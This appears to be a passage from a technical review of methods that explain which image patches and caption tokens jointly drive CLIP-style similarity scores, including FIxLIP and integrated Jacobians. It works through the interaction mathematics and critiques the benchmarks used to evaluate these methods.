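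Moeller and colleagues object that InteractionLIME explains a local approximation instead of the original model, and that it needs extra optimization and tuning. The first objection matters only to the extent that the surrogate mispredicts the model's scores, which users can check on fresh masks. The second is harder to answer, because the user must choose how many masks to sample, how to weight them, and how many features to hide in each, and different choices can give a different W. With 196 patches and 30 tokens, W has 5,880 entries to estimate.

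### The masking game behind FIxLIP

Baniecki and colleagues add the missing terms in FIxLIP, short for faithful interaction explanations of language-image pre-training models. They describe masking as a cooperative game, in which the patches and tokens are the players and v(M) is what a group of players achieves together. FIxLIP approximates this game with

$$\hat v(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

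The constant e₀ is the predicted score when every feature is hidden, e_i is the main effect of feature i, and e_ij is the interaction between features i and j. The pairs include two patches or two tokens as well as one of each, so 196 patches and 30 tokens give 25,652 coefficients.

Hidden patches are set to zero after CLIP's preprocessing, which subtracts an average color, so they appear roughly gray instead of black. Hidden tokens keep their positions in the text, but an attention mask makes the encoder ignore them. The text's start and end markers always stay visible and receive no attribution. Baniecki and colleagues found that the score of a fully hidden input stays about constant regardless of how many positions the text has. They also explain the cosine after CLIP multiplies it by its learned factor of about 100, so a FIxLIP interaction of 2 corresponds to about 0.02 in the cosine.

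The coefficients minimize a weighted squared error over all possible masks:

$$\sum_M p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\big(v(M)-\hat v(M)\big)^2$$

Here n is the number of features and |M| is the number of visible ones. A mask's weight is its probability when each feature independently stays visible with probability p. With 226 features there are about 10⁶⁸ masks, too many to evaluate, so FIxLIP samples masks with these probabilities and fits the coefficients by least squares.

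The setting p determines which inputs the explanation describes. At p = 0.5, an image with 196 patches has 98 visible on average, with a standard deviation of 7, so more than three quarters are almost never visible at once. Photographs and captions with half their content missing are unlike CLIP's training data, and the model's responses to them may reveal little about its normal behavior. At p = 0.7, about 137 patches are visible on average, and the inputs are more realistic.

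Raising p further makes interactions harder to estimate, because the estimate also depends on masks that hide both members of a pair. The share of such masks is 25% at p = 0.5, 9% at p = 0.7, and 1% at p = 0.9. For the same number of masks and the same error in the fit, the variance of an estimated interaction is about 1.4 times as high at 0.7 as at 0.5, and nearly 8 times as high at 0.9. Baniecki and colleagues mainly use 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

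### Banzhaf interactions as dot products

With an exact fit, e_ij is the average of Δ_ij(S) over random contexts in which each other feature is visible with probability p. Game theorists call this average a weighted Banzhaf interaction. At p = 0.5, all contexts count equally, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf interaction.

For a patch and a token, the result has a simple form. The two brackets in the dot product above depend on separate random masks, one for the image and one for the text. The average of their dot product is therefore the dot product of their averages:

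$$e_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[g(S_a\cup\{i\})-g(S_a)\big]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[h(S_b\cup\{j\})-h(S_b)\big]$$

FIxLIP's patch-token interactions thus form a table of dot products between contribution vectors, like those from integrated Jacobians. Integrated Jacobians compute these vectors by averaging the encoder's derivatives as all features move together from reference to input, while FIxLIP averages the change in the embedding when one feature is added to a random selection of others.

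In FIxLIP, the image's contribution vectors generally don't add up to the photograph's embedding minus the fully masked image's embedding, so the patch-token interactions don't add up to D. Splitting each encoder's embedding by Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of adding the features, would make both sums match.

When Baniecki and colleagues collapse FIxLIP's coefficients into a single heat map, the value of feature i is

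$$e_i+p\sum_{j\neq i}e_{ij}$$

The factor p reflects that the other feature is visible in only that share of the masks.

### Three features that only work together

The simplest game that pairs cannot fully describe is v = 2x₁x₂x₃, where v is the score and each xᵢ is 1 if feature i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The score is 2 when all three are visible and 0 otherwise.

At p = 0.5, one can find the best approximation by writing each x as ½ + u, where u is ½ or −½. Multiplying out gives a constant, terms with one u, terms with two, and the single term 2u₁u₂u₃. The last term needs all three features at once. Since the u's are independent and average zero, it is uncorrelated with all the other terms, so the best pairwise fit simply omits it. In terms of the original features, what remains is

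$$\hat v=0.25-0.5\,(x_1+x_2+x_3)+(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)$$

Each pair has a coefficient of 1, each single feature has a coefficient of −0.5, and the constant is 0.25. With all features visible, the approximation gives 0.25 − 1.5 + 3 = 1.75 instead of 2. It is off by 0.25 for each of the eight masks, because the omitted term is always 0.25 or −0.25.

The main effects are negative because they offset pair interactions that are too high when only two features are visible. The negative values do not mean that any feature lowers the score by itself, since revealing one feature while the others are hidden does not change the true score.

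Suppose x₁ and x₂ are patches and x₃ is a token, which gives the earlier encoder that multiplies its two image features. FIxLIP and integrated Jacobians both assign 1 to each patch-token pair. But FIxLIP also assigns an interaction of 1 to the pair of patches, which would be 0 for an encoder that averages them. FIxLIP can therefore distinguish the two encoders, which integrated Jacobians cannot do.

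The table compares this result with a higher value of p and with two kinds of Shapley interactions:

| Method | constant | each feature | each pair | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf, p = 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Banzhaf, p = 0.7 | 0.69 | −0.98 | 1.4 | 1.95 |
| faithful Shapley | 0 | −0.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |

Raising p to 0.7 brings the total closer to the true score of the full input, but it also raises the predicted score of the empty input, whose true score is 0, from 0.25 to 0.69. Faithful Shapley interactions use the same pairwise model as FIxLIP but force it to match the true scores of the empty and full inputs exactly. Shapley-Taylor interactions assign each single feature its effect when everything else is hidden, which is 0 here, and divide the joint effect of 2 equally among the three pairs.

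Shapley methods also give substantial weight to both nearly empty and nearly complete inputs, because a feature is equally likely to appear at any position in a random order. Weighted Banzhaf interactions instead concentrate on inputs with about a fraction p of their features visible. Shapley interactions are the better choice if attributions must add up to the score, while Banzhaf interactions let the user decide how realistic most of the masked inputs should be.

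Neither approach gives the group of three its own value. Baniecki and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a sign with the word "town", where a patch containing the T and part of the O interacts strongly with both another patch of the word and the text token "town". They suggest that all three may interact as a group, but the pair values alone cannot confirm this.

### Reusing every masked image with every masked text

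A dual encoder embeds the image and text separately, so each masked image can be compared with every masked text without running the encoders again. With 1,000 masked versions of the image and 1,000 of the text, 2,000 encoder passes give a million scores. Sampling a new mask for the whole image-text pair for each score would take two million passes.

The Banzhaf version masks image patches and text tokens independently, so every combination of a sampled image mask and a sampled text mask is a valid sample. Shapley weights depend on the total number of visible features in both inputs, and according to Baniecki and colleagues, it is unknown whether these weights factor into separate distributions for image and text.

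A million scores from 2,000 embeddings are less informative than a million independent samples, since each masked image appears in 1,000 of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove bounds on this loss. For m_a image masks and m_b text masks, let V be the variance of the squared error for one random mask. The variance of the average squared error then satisfies

$$\frac{V}{m_a m_b}\;\le\;\mathrm{Var}\;\le\;\frac{m_a+m_b}{m_a m_b}\,V$$

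With 1,000 masked versions of each input, the variance is between V/1,000,000 and V/500, so the scores are as good as somewhere between 500 and a million independent ones. These bounds apply to the estimated error of a given explanation, not directly to the precision of the individual interactions.

Baniecki and colleagues found that reusing the embeddings made the model's share of the computation more than 20 times faster on SigLIP-2, a later dual encoder from Google. The entire explanation, including sampling and regression, became about 5 times faster. Their comparisons used 2²¹ scores (about 2.1 million) for Banzhaf interactions and 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) for Shapley interactions, and the two took roughly the same time.

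### Shortcuts for 25,425 pairs

The 1,000 masked images are too few to determine the 19,110 interactions between pairs of patches, even though the million scores far outnumber the 25,652 coefficients. These interactions depend only on which patches are visible, so averaging the scores over the texts leaves only 1,000 numbers to estimate them from, and many different sets of values would fit equally well. The patch-token interactions don't have this problem because they are estimated from the combinations of image and text masks.

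Baniecki and colleagues divide the budget by giving more masks to the input with more features. For 49 patches and 10 tokens, they split the 2.1 million scores into about 7,100 masked images and 300 masked texts. The number of masked images is then well above the number of pairs of patches, which is 1,176. For models with 196 patches, they reduce the number of pairs instead.

One shortcut keeps only the 5,880 patch-token pairs. If the model still includes the constant and main effects, an exact fit gives the same patch-token interactions, because independent masks make the different pairs separable. Only the constant and main effects change, absorbing part of what the omitted pairs explained. With a limited number of masks, however, the omitted pairs add noise to the fit. Leaving them out also removes the patch-patch interaction that FIxLIP would use to distinguish the multiplying encoder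 from the averaging one.

The other shortcut first estimates a first-order value for every feature, then computes interactions only among the 72 features with the largest absolute values, which leaves 2,556 pairs. But opposing interactions can cancel in a first-order value. A patch that strongly raises the score with "cat" and lowers it equally with "dog" could get a value near zero and be dropped, even though its interactions are the kind the method is meant to find.

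The fitted coefficients also predict the score of any combination of features, so one can search for the most important set of a given size. With single-feature values, one picks the features with the highest values, so a larger set always contains the smaller one. With interactions, a larger set can drop features that a smaller one included. In one example with a man, a child and pizza, a small set includes the child and the matching patches, but a larger set replaces them with "man", "pizza" and the corresponding parts of the image. Checking every set would take too long, so Baniecki and colleagues use a greedy search that adds features one by one. This can miss the best set, and it can still take a few minutes for 226 features.

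### Masking phrases instead of word pieces

Masking individual tokens can produce strange texts when a word spans several tokens. BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on biomedical images and texts, splits "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Hiding only "dle" leaves "sad", which has a different meaning. Treating each token as a feature also adds features, and therefore pairs, that a doctor would not find useful.

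Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) address this in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*. Their method, ParseFIxLIP, hides or reveals related tokens together and leaves the rest of FIxLIP unchanged. It uses a dependency parser, a program that represents a sentence as a tree linking each word to the word it modifies. Their main strategy follows the tree's branches to group words with their modifiers, so "saddle embolus", for example, becomes a single player in the game. They also tested two simpler strategies, which join word pieces into words or words into noun phrases.

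On 128 short captions from ROCOv2, a collection of radiology images, both tree-based grouping and noun phrases predicted the ranking of masked inputs well, with median correlations close to 0.9. Their median adjusted R², the share of variation in the scores that the explanation accounts for, minus a penalty for additional coefficients, was above 0.7. Tree-based grouping was slightly better than individual tokens at identifying features that raise or lower the score when inserted or deleted (0.79 against 0.73), but this difference is small compared with the reported spreads of 0.41 and 0.34.

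For captions of more than 30 words, grouping the text into fewer than 15 units gave a much higher adjusted R² than using individual tokens. With individual tokens, the value was negative in two samples. Rymarski and colleagues attribute the difference to the large number of token-level features and to correlations among them. The number of coefficients alone seems unlikely to explain the negative values. With 70 features there are 2,485 main effects and interactions, so if the researchers calculated R² from all 50,000 sampled masks, the adjusted value is negative only if the unadjusted one is below about 0.05. Either the token-level explanation fitted these samples very poorly, or they used far fewer masks to calculate R².

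Grouping tokens also changes the prediction task, because it changes which masked texts can occur as well as the explanation used to predict their scores. Predictions may improve because masking whole phrases changes the score more regularly, even if the attribution explains the effects of individual tokens no better.

On the insertion and deletion test with long captions, attributions to individual tokens scored slightly higher than attributions to groups of tokens. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that token-level attributions track the model's scattered responses to background noise and adverbs, which grouping is meant to hide. But an explanation of the model should include those words if they affect the score.

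For the caption "CT angiogram with saddle embolus", grouping moves most of the attribution from the general term "angiogram" to the name of the clot. This is easier to read, but a single value for a group such as "right kidney" cannot show whether the model used the word "right", which can be critical in medicine. To check this, one would have to mask "right" separately or replace it with "left".

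### Dividing a heat map among words

In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) combine masking with first-order heat maps. For vision-language encoders, they mask only the text. They use an existing method, such as Grad-ECLIP, to compute the image's heat map for every subset of the caption's tokens, then divide the value at each patch among the tokens with the Shapley value.

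Let u_i(T) be the heat map's value at patch i when the text contains only the tokens T. With n tokens in the caption, the meta-attribution of token j to patch i is

$$\varphi_{j\to i}=\sum_{T\not\ni j}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\Big[u_i(T\cup\{j\})-u_i(T)\Big]$$

The sum covers every subset T without token j. Suppose a patch that shows a black dog has a value of 0 for an empty text, 0.3 for "black", 0.5 for "dog", and 0.6 for "black dog". Adding "black" first raises the value by 0.3, while adding it after "dog" raises it by 0.1, so "black" receives the average, 0.2. Adding "dog" first raises the value by 0.5, and adding it after "black" raises it by 0.3, so "dog" receives 0.4, and the two tokens together account for the full value of 0.6.

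This extends the earlier method of subtracting the heat map computed without a word from the one computed with it. That method removes each word only from the full caption, so it would give "black" 0.1 and "dog" 0.3 and leave 0.2 unassigned. Averaging over all subsets solves this problem because, for each patch, the meta-attributions add up to the value for the full caption minus the value for an empty text.

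They do not generally add up to the similarity score, because they only divide the original map, and maps such as Grad-ECLIP's do not add up to the score. The image also stays fully visible, so the result measures how a word changes the value a method gives a patch, not how the score changes when both the word and the patch are removed.

Here, the entries show how words influence the attributions of patches. One could instead hide patches and divide the attributions of words among them, which might give a different matrix. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli mention this possibility but do not investigate it.

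With MaskCLIP, one of their heat-map methods, the result is again a table of dot products. MaskCLIP sends each patch's vector from the last attention layer through CLIP's final projections, then takes its cosine with the text embedding. The patch vectors stay the same for every subset of the caption, so using Shapley values to divide the cosines among the words gives the same result as dividing the rescaled text embedding that way and taking each part's dot products with the patch vectors.

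The number of subsets doubles with each token, so a caption of 10 tokens has 1,024. The researchers compute Shapley values exactly when there are fewer than 20 players. They can also measure how two words jointly affect a patch, which gives a number for a group of three features (two tokens and a patch). With "hot" and "dog", this shows whether the combination changes the heat map beyond their separate effects.

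To test the method, they placed four photographs in a grid and used a text that names between one and four of the objects. Their measure is the share of absolute attribution that has the right sign: positive for a word and the photograph of its object, negative for a word and the other photographs. The table shows the results with four objects, before and after applying meta-attribution:

| Heat map | CLIP ViT-B/16 | MetaCLIP-2 ViT-H/14 | SigLIP-2 ViT-B/32 |
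|---|---|---|---|
| attention-based | 0.25 → 0.90 | 0.25 → 0.86 | 0.25 → 0.82 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.25 → 0.89 | not reported | 0.29 → 0.91 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.25 → 0.84 | 0.25 → 0.80 | 0.25 → 0.91 |

The original maps' score of 0.25 is a poor measure of their quality. If a map has no negative values and all four words share it, exactly a quarter of the total attribution goes to matching words and photographs, wherever the map is bright. The scores after meta-attribution are more informative, because a high score now requires connecting each word with the right photograph. On CLIP, the attention-based version scored higher than both integrated Jacobians (0.86) and FIxLIP (0.79). On MetaCLIP-2, a larger model of the same kind, it only matched integrated Jacobians at 0.86.

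The method of hiding words made little difference for CLIP and MetaCLIP-2. Masking the words' attention or replacing them with a filler token, instead of removing them, changed no result by more than 0.05. The choice of heat map can matter much more. MaskCLIP's maps were uninterpretable for MetaCLIP-2, so the researchers left that combination out. They suspect that after the model's 32 layers, each patch vector contains information from across the image. If so, dividing its value among the words would not show which region they describe.

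## How the methods fare in tests

Nobody knows the correct attribution matrix for a trained CLIP model, so researchers test attributions indirectly. Some hide the patches or words that a method ranks highest and record how far the similarity score falls. Others check whether the heat map for a word highlights the object the word names, or whether the attributions predict the scores of inputs with parts missing. Integrated Jacobians and FIxLIP each score best on some of these tests but not others, largely because the tests measure different things.

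### Hiding patches while the caption stays whole

A deletion test removes patches from the image, starting with those a method ranks highest, and computes the similarity score after each removal. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly and the area under the score curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds patches in the same order, so a large area indicates a good ranking. Sammani and colleagues adapted both tests to pairs of inputs. In their conditional version, one input changes while the other stays whole.

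Moeller and colleagues ran the conditional tests on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions and with boxes drawn around objects. They used OpenAI's CLIP and a CLIP model trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs, which they fine-tuned on COCO. The areas for removing and adding image patches are:

| Ranking | deletion, LAION (lower is better) | insertion, LAION (higher is better) | deletion, OpenAI | insertion, OpenAI |
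|---|---|---|---|---|
| integrated Jacobians | 65.94 | 113.35 | 16.33 | 24.43 |
| Interaction-CAM | 91.39 | 80.21 | 21.04 | 20.47 |
| InteractionLIME | 83.43 | 86.48 | 20.25 | 20.58 |
| products of output embeddings | 101.35 | 69.01 | 23.97 | 16.24 |
| products of hidden embeddings | 88.88 | 87.53 | 20.91 | 20.60 |
| random order | 85.04 | 85.18 | 20.47 | 20.47 |

The areas depend on the range of a model's scores, so only numbers in the same column are comparable. Compared with a random order, integrated Jacobians reduce the deletion area by 22% on the LAION model and 20% on the OpenAI model. Several of the other methods do worse than a random order, and the rest barely beat it. The Interaction-CAM row presumably shows Jacobians × inputs, the single-step version of integrated Jacobians with references of zero. Its poor results suggest that the averaging, the choice of references, or both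 matter a great deal.

On text, InteractionLIME does slightly better than integrated Jacobians for the LAION model, with a deletion area of 4.05 against 4.32 and an insertion area of 9.89 against 9.26. For the OpenAI model, the two methods are practically tied. Moeller and colleagues suspect that InteractionLIME does well on text because a caption has only about 10 tokens, while an image has about 200 patches.

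The sample size supports this explanation. They fitted InteractionLIME to 1,000 masked pairs, but a table for 196 patches and 10 tokens has 1,960 weights. Pairing every masked image with every masked text, as FIxLIP does, would have given far more scores. They also had to write their own version of InteractionLIME because its developers had not released code, and they found the fit sensitive to its settings. The weak image results may therefore be due more to this fit than to the bilinear model behind it.

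### A reversed ranking does almost as well

A deletion test needs one number per patch, but an attribution matrix has one for every pair of patch and token. Moeller and colleagues remove "the most attributed features in one input", which for a whole caption presumably means the patches with the largest row sums. If so, the test does not check which patches are paired with which words. The two models of the cat-and-dog photograph have the same row sums, so the test would remove patches in the same order and produce the same curve for both.

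Adding patches highest-ranked first produces the same partly masked images as removing them lowest-ranked first, in the opposite order. Reversing a ranking therefore swaps its insertion and deletion areas, provided both tests fill the hidden patches in the same way. The table suggests that they do, because the two areas are nearly equal for random orders.

The product of output embeddings, a much simpler method than integrated Jacobians, would nearly match them on these tests if its ranking were reversed. On the LAION model, its deletion area would be 69.01, against 65.94 for integrated Jacobians, and its insertion area would be 101.35, against 113.35. On the OpenAI model, its deletion area would be 16.24, marginally better than 16.33, and its insertion area would be 23.97, against 24.43. Li and colleagues had already proposed inverting these maps, so the reversal doesn't depend on hindsight.

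Moeller and colleagues did not include a first-order heat map in this comparison, although it would be the natural baseline. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) compared several such maps on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with random noise in 100 steps, until about half the image had been replaced, and measured how often CLIP still chose the correct label. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.383 for raw attention weights and 0.246 for Grad-ECLIP.

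Their own method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), groups patches with similar embeddings, stops the rest of the network from attending to one group at a time, and records how far the similarity score falls. It reached a deletion area of 0.181 and also had the best insertion area, 0.418 against 0.384 for Grad-ECLIP. These areas measure classification accuracy rather than similarity, so they are not comparable with those of Moeller and colleagues. Still, they show that a first-order map can do well at deletion without dividing the score among words.

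### Hiding parts of both inputs

Sammani and colleagues also proposed a simultaneous version of the tests, which removes pixels from both inputs at each step. They tried both versions on pairs of images with five similarity models that learn from images alone. For one of these models, SimCLRv2, the two versions rank methods in opposite orders:

| Method | conditional deletion | simultaneous deletion |
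|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM applied to each image | 0.236 | 0.764 |
| best Interaction-CAM variant on conditional deletion | 0.228 | 0.765 or 0.778 |
| input × gradient | 0.102 | 0.895 |

Lower is better in both columns. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient gives by far the best result when the second image is left intact, but the worst of the three when pixels are removed from both images. Two Interaction-CAM variants tie at 0.228 in the conditional test, so the last column lists a value for each.

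Sammani and colleagues attribute a slow fall in similarity in the simultaneous test to the remaining context, which they say still supports the match. The fall is probably also slow because removing content from both images removes their differences. If the same filler replaced every pixel in both, the images would be identical and their cosine would be 1. A method can therefore score worse for removing the pixels that distinguish the two images. This problem is specific to inputs of the same kind, since an image and a caption don't become identical when both are empty.

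Multiplying gradients across inputs may not help by itself. For MoCov3, the only Vision Transformer among the five models, Grad-CAM had a conditional deletion area of 0.376, while all the Interaction-CAM variants with the interaction term between gradients were worse, at 0.467 to 0.478.

### The pointing game

The pointing game tests whether a method can locate an object named in the caption. Moeller and colleagues sum the columns for the object's name to get a heat map, then compare the map with a hand-drawn box around the object. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the highest-valued patch lies inside the box. Energy is the share of the map's positive attribution that lies inside the box, and is usually reported as a median.

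They used about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO and 8,000 from Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. They kept only objects that were the sole example of their class in the picture and had a box larger than one patch. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model, the results in percent are:

| Method | accuracy, COCO | median energy, COCO | accuracy, Flickr30k | median energy, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
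| integrated Jacobians | 79.0 | 72.3 | 72.1 | 64.4 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6 | 38.6 | 51.4 | 33.5 |
| products of hidden embeddings | 38.1 | 29.8 | 37.4 | 29.5 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9 | 27.9 | 33.1 | 25.8 |
| products of output embeddings | 21.4 | 18.1 | 23.3 | 19.5 |

Moeller and colleagues also tested whether the whole distribution of energy values was higher for integrated Jacobians, and found a significant difference (p < 0.001). The COCO results are safer to rely on than the Flickr30k results, because for Flickr30k the paper lists the same two Interaction-CAM values for the OpenAI model and the fine-tuned LAION model, which looks like a copying error.

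This test uses the columns of one word or phrase, so it comes closer to checking the pairing than deletion does, but only when the photograph contains something else that a method could plausibly highlight. If a horse fills most of the picture, almost any map will highlight the horse. The chance that a random patch falls inside the box equals the box's share of the image, and the results do not include this baseline. A heat map for the whole caption would be another useful control, because the amount by which the map for "horse" beats it would show how much the pairing contributes.

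Sammani and colleagues reject tests of this kind for similarity models. They argue that a classifier has to find an object to name it, whereas a similarity model only needs some feature that the two inputs share, so its explanation rarely covers the whole object. This is a good objection to measures that compare the shape of the highlighted area with the shape of the box, but it is weaker here, because a map that highlights only the horse's head scores perfectly on both accuracy and energy.

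A harder problem is that the score depends on both the quality of the explanation and the model's own grounding. In one of Moeller and colleagues' examples, the attribution extends beyond the object to the tennis court around it. If CLIP uses the court to recognize the object, a correct explanation scores lower for showing this. The same method on the same architecture scores 63.3% on COCO for the LAION model before fine-tuning and 83.2% afterward. An accuracy of 79% therefore doesn't mean that 79% of the explanations are correct.

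Comparing methods on one model removes much of this problem, since the model's grounding is then the same for all of them. But a method that always highlights objects and never their surroundings would still score highest, even if the model relied on the surroundings. Integrated Jacobians also beat Interaction-CAM by a wide margin in the deletion tests, which do not use boxes, so a bias toward objects is unlikely to explain their whole lead.

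### Four photographs in a grid

Baniecki and colleagues designed a version of the pointing game in which the pairing matters more. They combined photographs from ten ImageNet classes into grids of four, such as a goldfish, a husky, a pizza and a tractor. The text names one of the objects, then two, three and finally all four. For each word k, let P_k be the sum of its positive entries with its own photograph, N_k the absolute sum of its negative entries with the other three, and T_k the absolute sum of all its entries. The recognition score is

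$$R=\frac{\sum_k (P_k+N_k)}{\sum_k T_k}$$

An explanation scores 1 if every word has only positive entries with its own photograph and only negative entries elsewhere. Averages over 500 inputs for CLIP ViT-B/32 are:

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values of single features | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
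| integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Grad-ECLIP's decline is almost entirely due to how the score is defined. If all the named words share one map that has no negative values and lies completely on the named photographs, the score is 1 with one object, 0.5 with two, 0.33 with three and 0.25 with four. Grad-ECLIP comes close to these limits when there are two or more objects. The decline confirms that a single map cannot separate several words, but it doesn't show that Grad-ECLIP's map is in the wrong place.

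The comparison among pairwise methods is more informative, but its baseline needs correcting. Baniecki and colleagues give a random explanation a score of 0.25, which holds for explanations without negative entries. A table of random signs would score 0.5 on average, because half of its entries would have the right sign. A table with the same negative number in every cell would score 0.75, because three of the four photographs should have negative entries for any given word.

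By this standard, integrated Jacobians' score of 0.73 with one object is unimpressive, and results vary widely between grids (standard deviation 0.20). Their score of 0.92 with four objects is strong and varies much less (standard deviation 0.05). The pattern is the same on the larger ViT-B/16, where FIxLIP with p = 0.5 leads by 0.81 to 0.73 with one object, while integrated Jacobians lead by 0.87 to 0.81 with four.

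Naming more objects may make the task easier for integrated Jacobians because of the cosine. Rescaling the text embedding to length 1 makes the words of a text compete, since adding "pizza" turns the embedding away from "husky". The contribution vector for "pizza" then tends to have a negative product with the husky's patches, which improves the test score. A text with one word has no such competition. If this is right, part of the improvement comes from how the similarity score is computed rather than from any recognition of a mismatch.

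### Predicting the scores of masked inputs

The same researchers introduced two tests of how well an explanation predicts the model's score when only some patches and words are visible. Both tests calculate the prediction by adding up the explanation's values for all the visible features and all the pairs of visible features.

For the curve test, they use the explanation to search for the k features with the highest predicted score and the k features with the lowest. They then run the model on both selections and add up the differences over all sizes:

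$$\text{area}=\sum_k\big[v(M_k^{\max})-v(M_k^{\min})\big]$$

Here v is the model's actual score, and M_k^max and M_k^min are the two selections of size k. A random explanation gets about 0. This measure extends ordinary insertion and deletion curves because a larger selection doesn't have to contain the smaller one.

Pairwise information can help in this test because a good way to get a low score is to keep words while hiding the image regions that match them. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, FIxLIP hides the faces of a man and a child but keeps "man", "child" and "smiling" in the caption, and the score falls below that of a completely masked input. Hiding redundant parts can also raise the score above that of the full image and caption.

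The second test measures rank correlation. For each image-caption pair, Baniecki and colleagues mask 1,000 random combinations of patches and words, then check how closely the explanation's ranking of these combinations matches their ranking by actual similarity score. The test must use ranks because methods such as Grad-ECLIP produce values on a different scale from the similarity score.

FIxLIP does best on both tests. The competing methods reach rank correlations of only about 0.5, and integrated Jacobians do poorly on the curves. That curve comparison covers only ViT-B/32, because the published code for integrated Jacobians ran out of memory on ViT-B/16 when texts had more than 24 tokens. This is probably a limit of the code, since the method itself only needs to store the contribution vectors.

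The sample is also skewed toward strong matches, because Baniecki and colleagues used the 1,000 COCO pairs that each CLIP model scored highest. These results therefore provide little evidence about captions that fit badly.

### Why the same method wins one test and loses another

Baniecki and colleagues argue that integrated Jacobians produce poor curves because the attribution matrix omits main effects and interactions within each encoder. These omissions don't lower the recognition score, which uses only patch-token pairs.

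A small example shows how they can matter for the curves. Suppose an image has three patches. Two of them, D₁ and D₂, show the same dog, and F shows a frisbee. The caption mentions both and stays visible. The model adds 0.06 to the score if it can see at least one dog patch, and 0.02 if it can see the frisbee. Integrated Jacobians, if they treat the two dog patches alike, give 0.03 to each of them and 0.02 to F. The predicted and actual gains are then:

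| Visible patches | actual gain | prediction from separate patches | prediction with an interaction between D₁ and D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ and D₂ | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| D₁ and F | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| all three | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Someone using integrated Jacobians to pick the best two patches would choose both dog patches and get 0.06. FIxLIP can assign 0.06 to each dog patch and −0.06 to the pair, which correctly identifies one dog patch and the frisbee as the better choice. Such redundancy is common in photographs because neighboring patches usually show the same object.

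The missing main effects are easier to fix. The contribution vectors p_i and q_j already contain them, since each embedding is the reference's embedding plus its contribution vectors. Multiplying out the dot product gives

$$f(a,b)=f(r_a,r_b)+\sum_i p_i\cdot h(r_b)+\sum_j g(r_a)\cdot q_j+\sum_i\sum_j p_i\cdot q_j$$

apart from integration error. The second and third terms are main effects of single patches and single tokens, and computing them takes only a few more dot products. Baniecki and colleagues compare the last term alone with an explanation that includes main effects. Adding the other terms would be a fairer test of integrated Jacobians, and would show how much of the gap comes from the interactions within each encoder, which this formula still lacks.

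The two methods also use different references. Integrated Jacobians usually attribute the score to features in a hidden layer, while FIxLIP masks the input. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of reference and layer.

The grid and the pointing game are more relevant to someone who wants to know which region goes with which word, and the curves to someone who wants to predict how cropping the picture or shortening the caption will change the score.

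### The objection that masked inputs are unnatural

All deletion tests give the model images of a kind that rarely or never appeared in its training data. The score may therefore fall because the deletion leaves an unnatural gap, rather than because the deleted content mattered. Agarwal and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that explain a model by covering parts of the image. The explanation can change depending on whether the filler is black, noise or blur, so CCI blocks attention to the patches without changing the pixels.

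Comparing each method with a random order partly addresses the objection, because the random order leaves just as many holes in the image. But those holes are scattered, while a method that ranks the dog highest leaves one large dog-shaped hole, and a model could still respond to that shape.

Moeller and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a test with natural inputs. They replace an object in the caption with a plausible but wrong one, which keeps the text realistic and the photograph intact. They then compare the score, and the attribution between the object's name and its box, before and after the change:

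| | similarity score falls | attribution falls |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, changed by hand | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| automatically generated captions | 89.1% | 74.1% |

The COCO result is encouraging, although the sample has only about 100 pairs. For the generated captions, the two percentages differ by 15 points, so in at least 15% of pairs the score falls but the attribution does not. In those pairs, the drop must appear in other cells of the matrix or come from the scores with the reference inputs, which the matrix leaves out. Moeller and colleagues report no results for competing methods on this test, so it supports integrated Jacobians but does not show that they do better than the alternatives.

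FIxLIP addresses the objection through p, the probability that a feature stays visible. Setting p = 0.7 gives better results on the curves while at most half of the input is missing, and p = 0.3 gives better results beyond that. An explanation fitted at p = 0.7 also transfers well to inputs masked at p = 0.3, much better than one fitted at 0.3 transfers to inputs masked at 0.7. This favors higher values of p, at least among those the researchers tried.

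### The objection that FIxLIP is judged on the game it fits

The rank correlation measures how well an explanation predicts the scores of randomly masked inputs, which is what FIxLIP's coefficients are fitted to do. The test also uses the same filler as the fit. Unsurprisingly, at each value of p tested, the version of FIxLIP fitted at that value beats the baselines. Integrated Jacobians were not designed to predict these scores.

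The test isn't circular, however, because its masks are new samples, and an explanation that merely reproduced the scores it was fitted to would fail. The result also shows that main effects and pairs predict much of CLIP's response to masking, which wasn't guaranteed. It does not establish that FIxLIP explains unmasked inputs better, or that it would still lead with another filler.

The curve test is somewhat more demanding, because it selects extreme inputs that random masks almost never produce, but it still hides features the same way as when the explanation was fitted. A more independent check would fit the explanation with one kind of masking and test it with another. The CCI experiments do something like this for first-order maps, since CCI blocks attention and the test replaces pixels with noise. CCI still outperforms the other methods tested.

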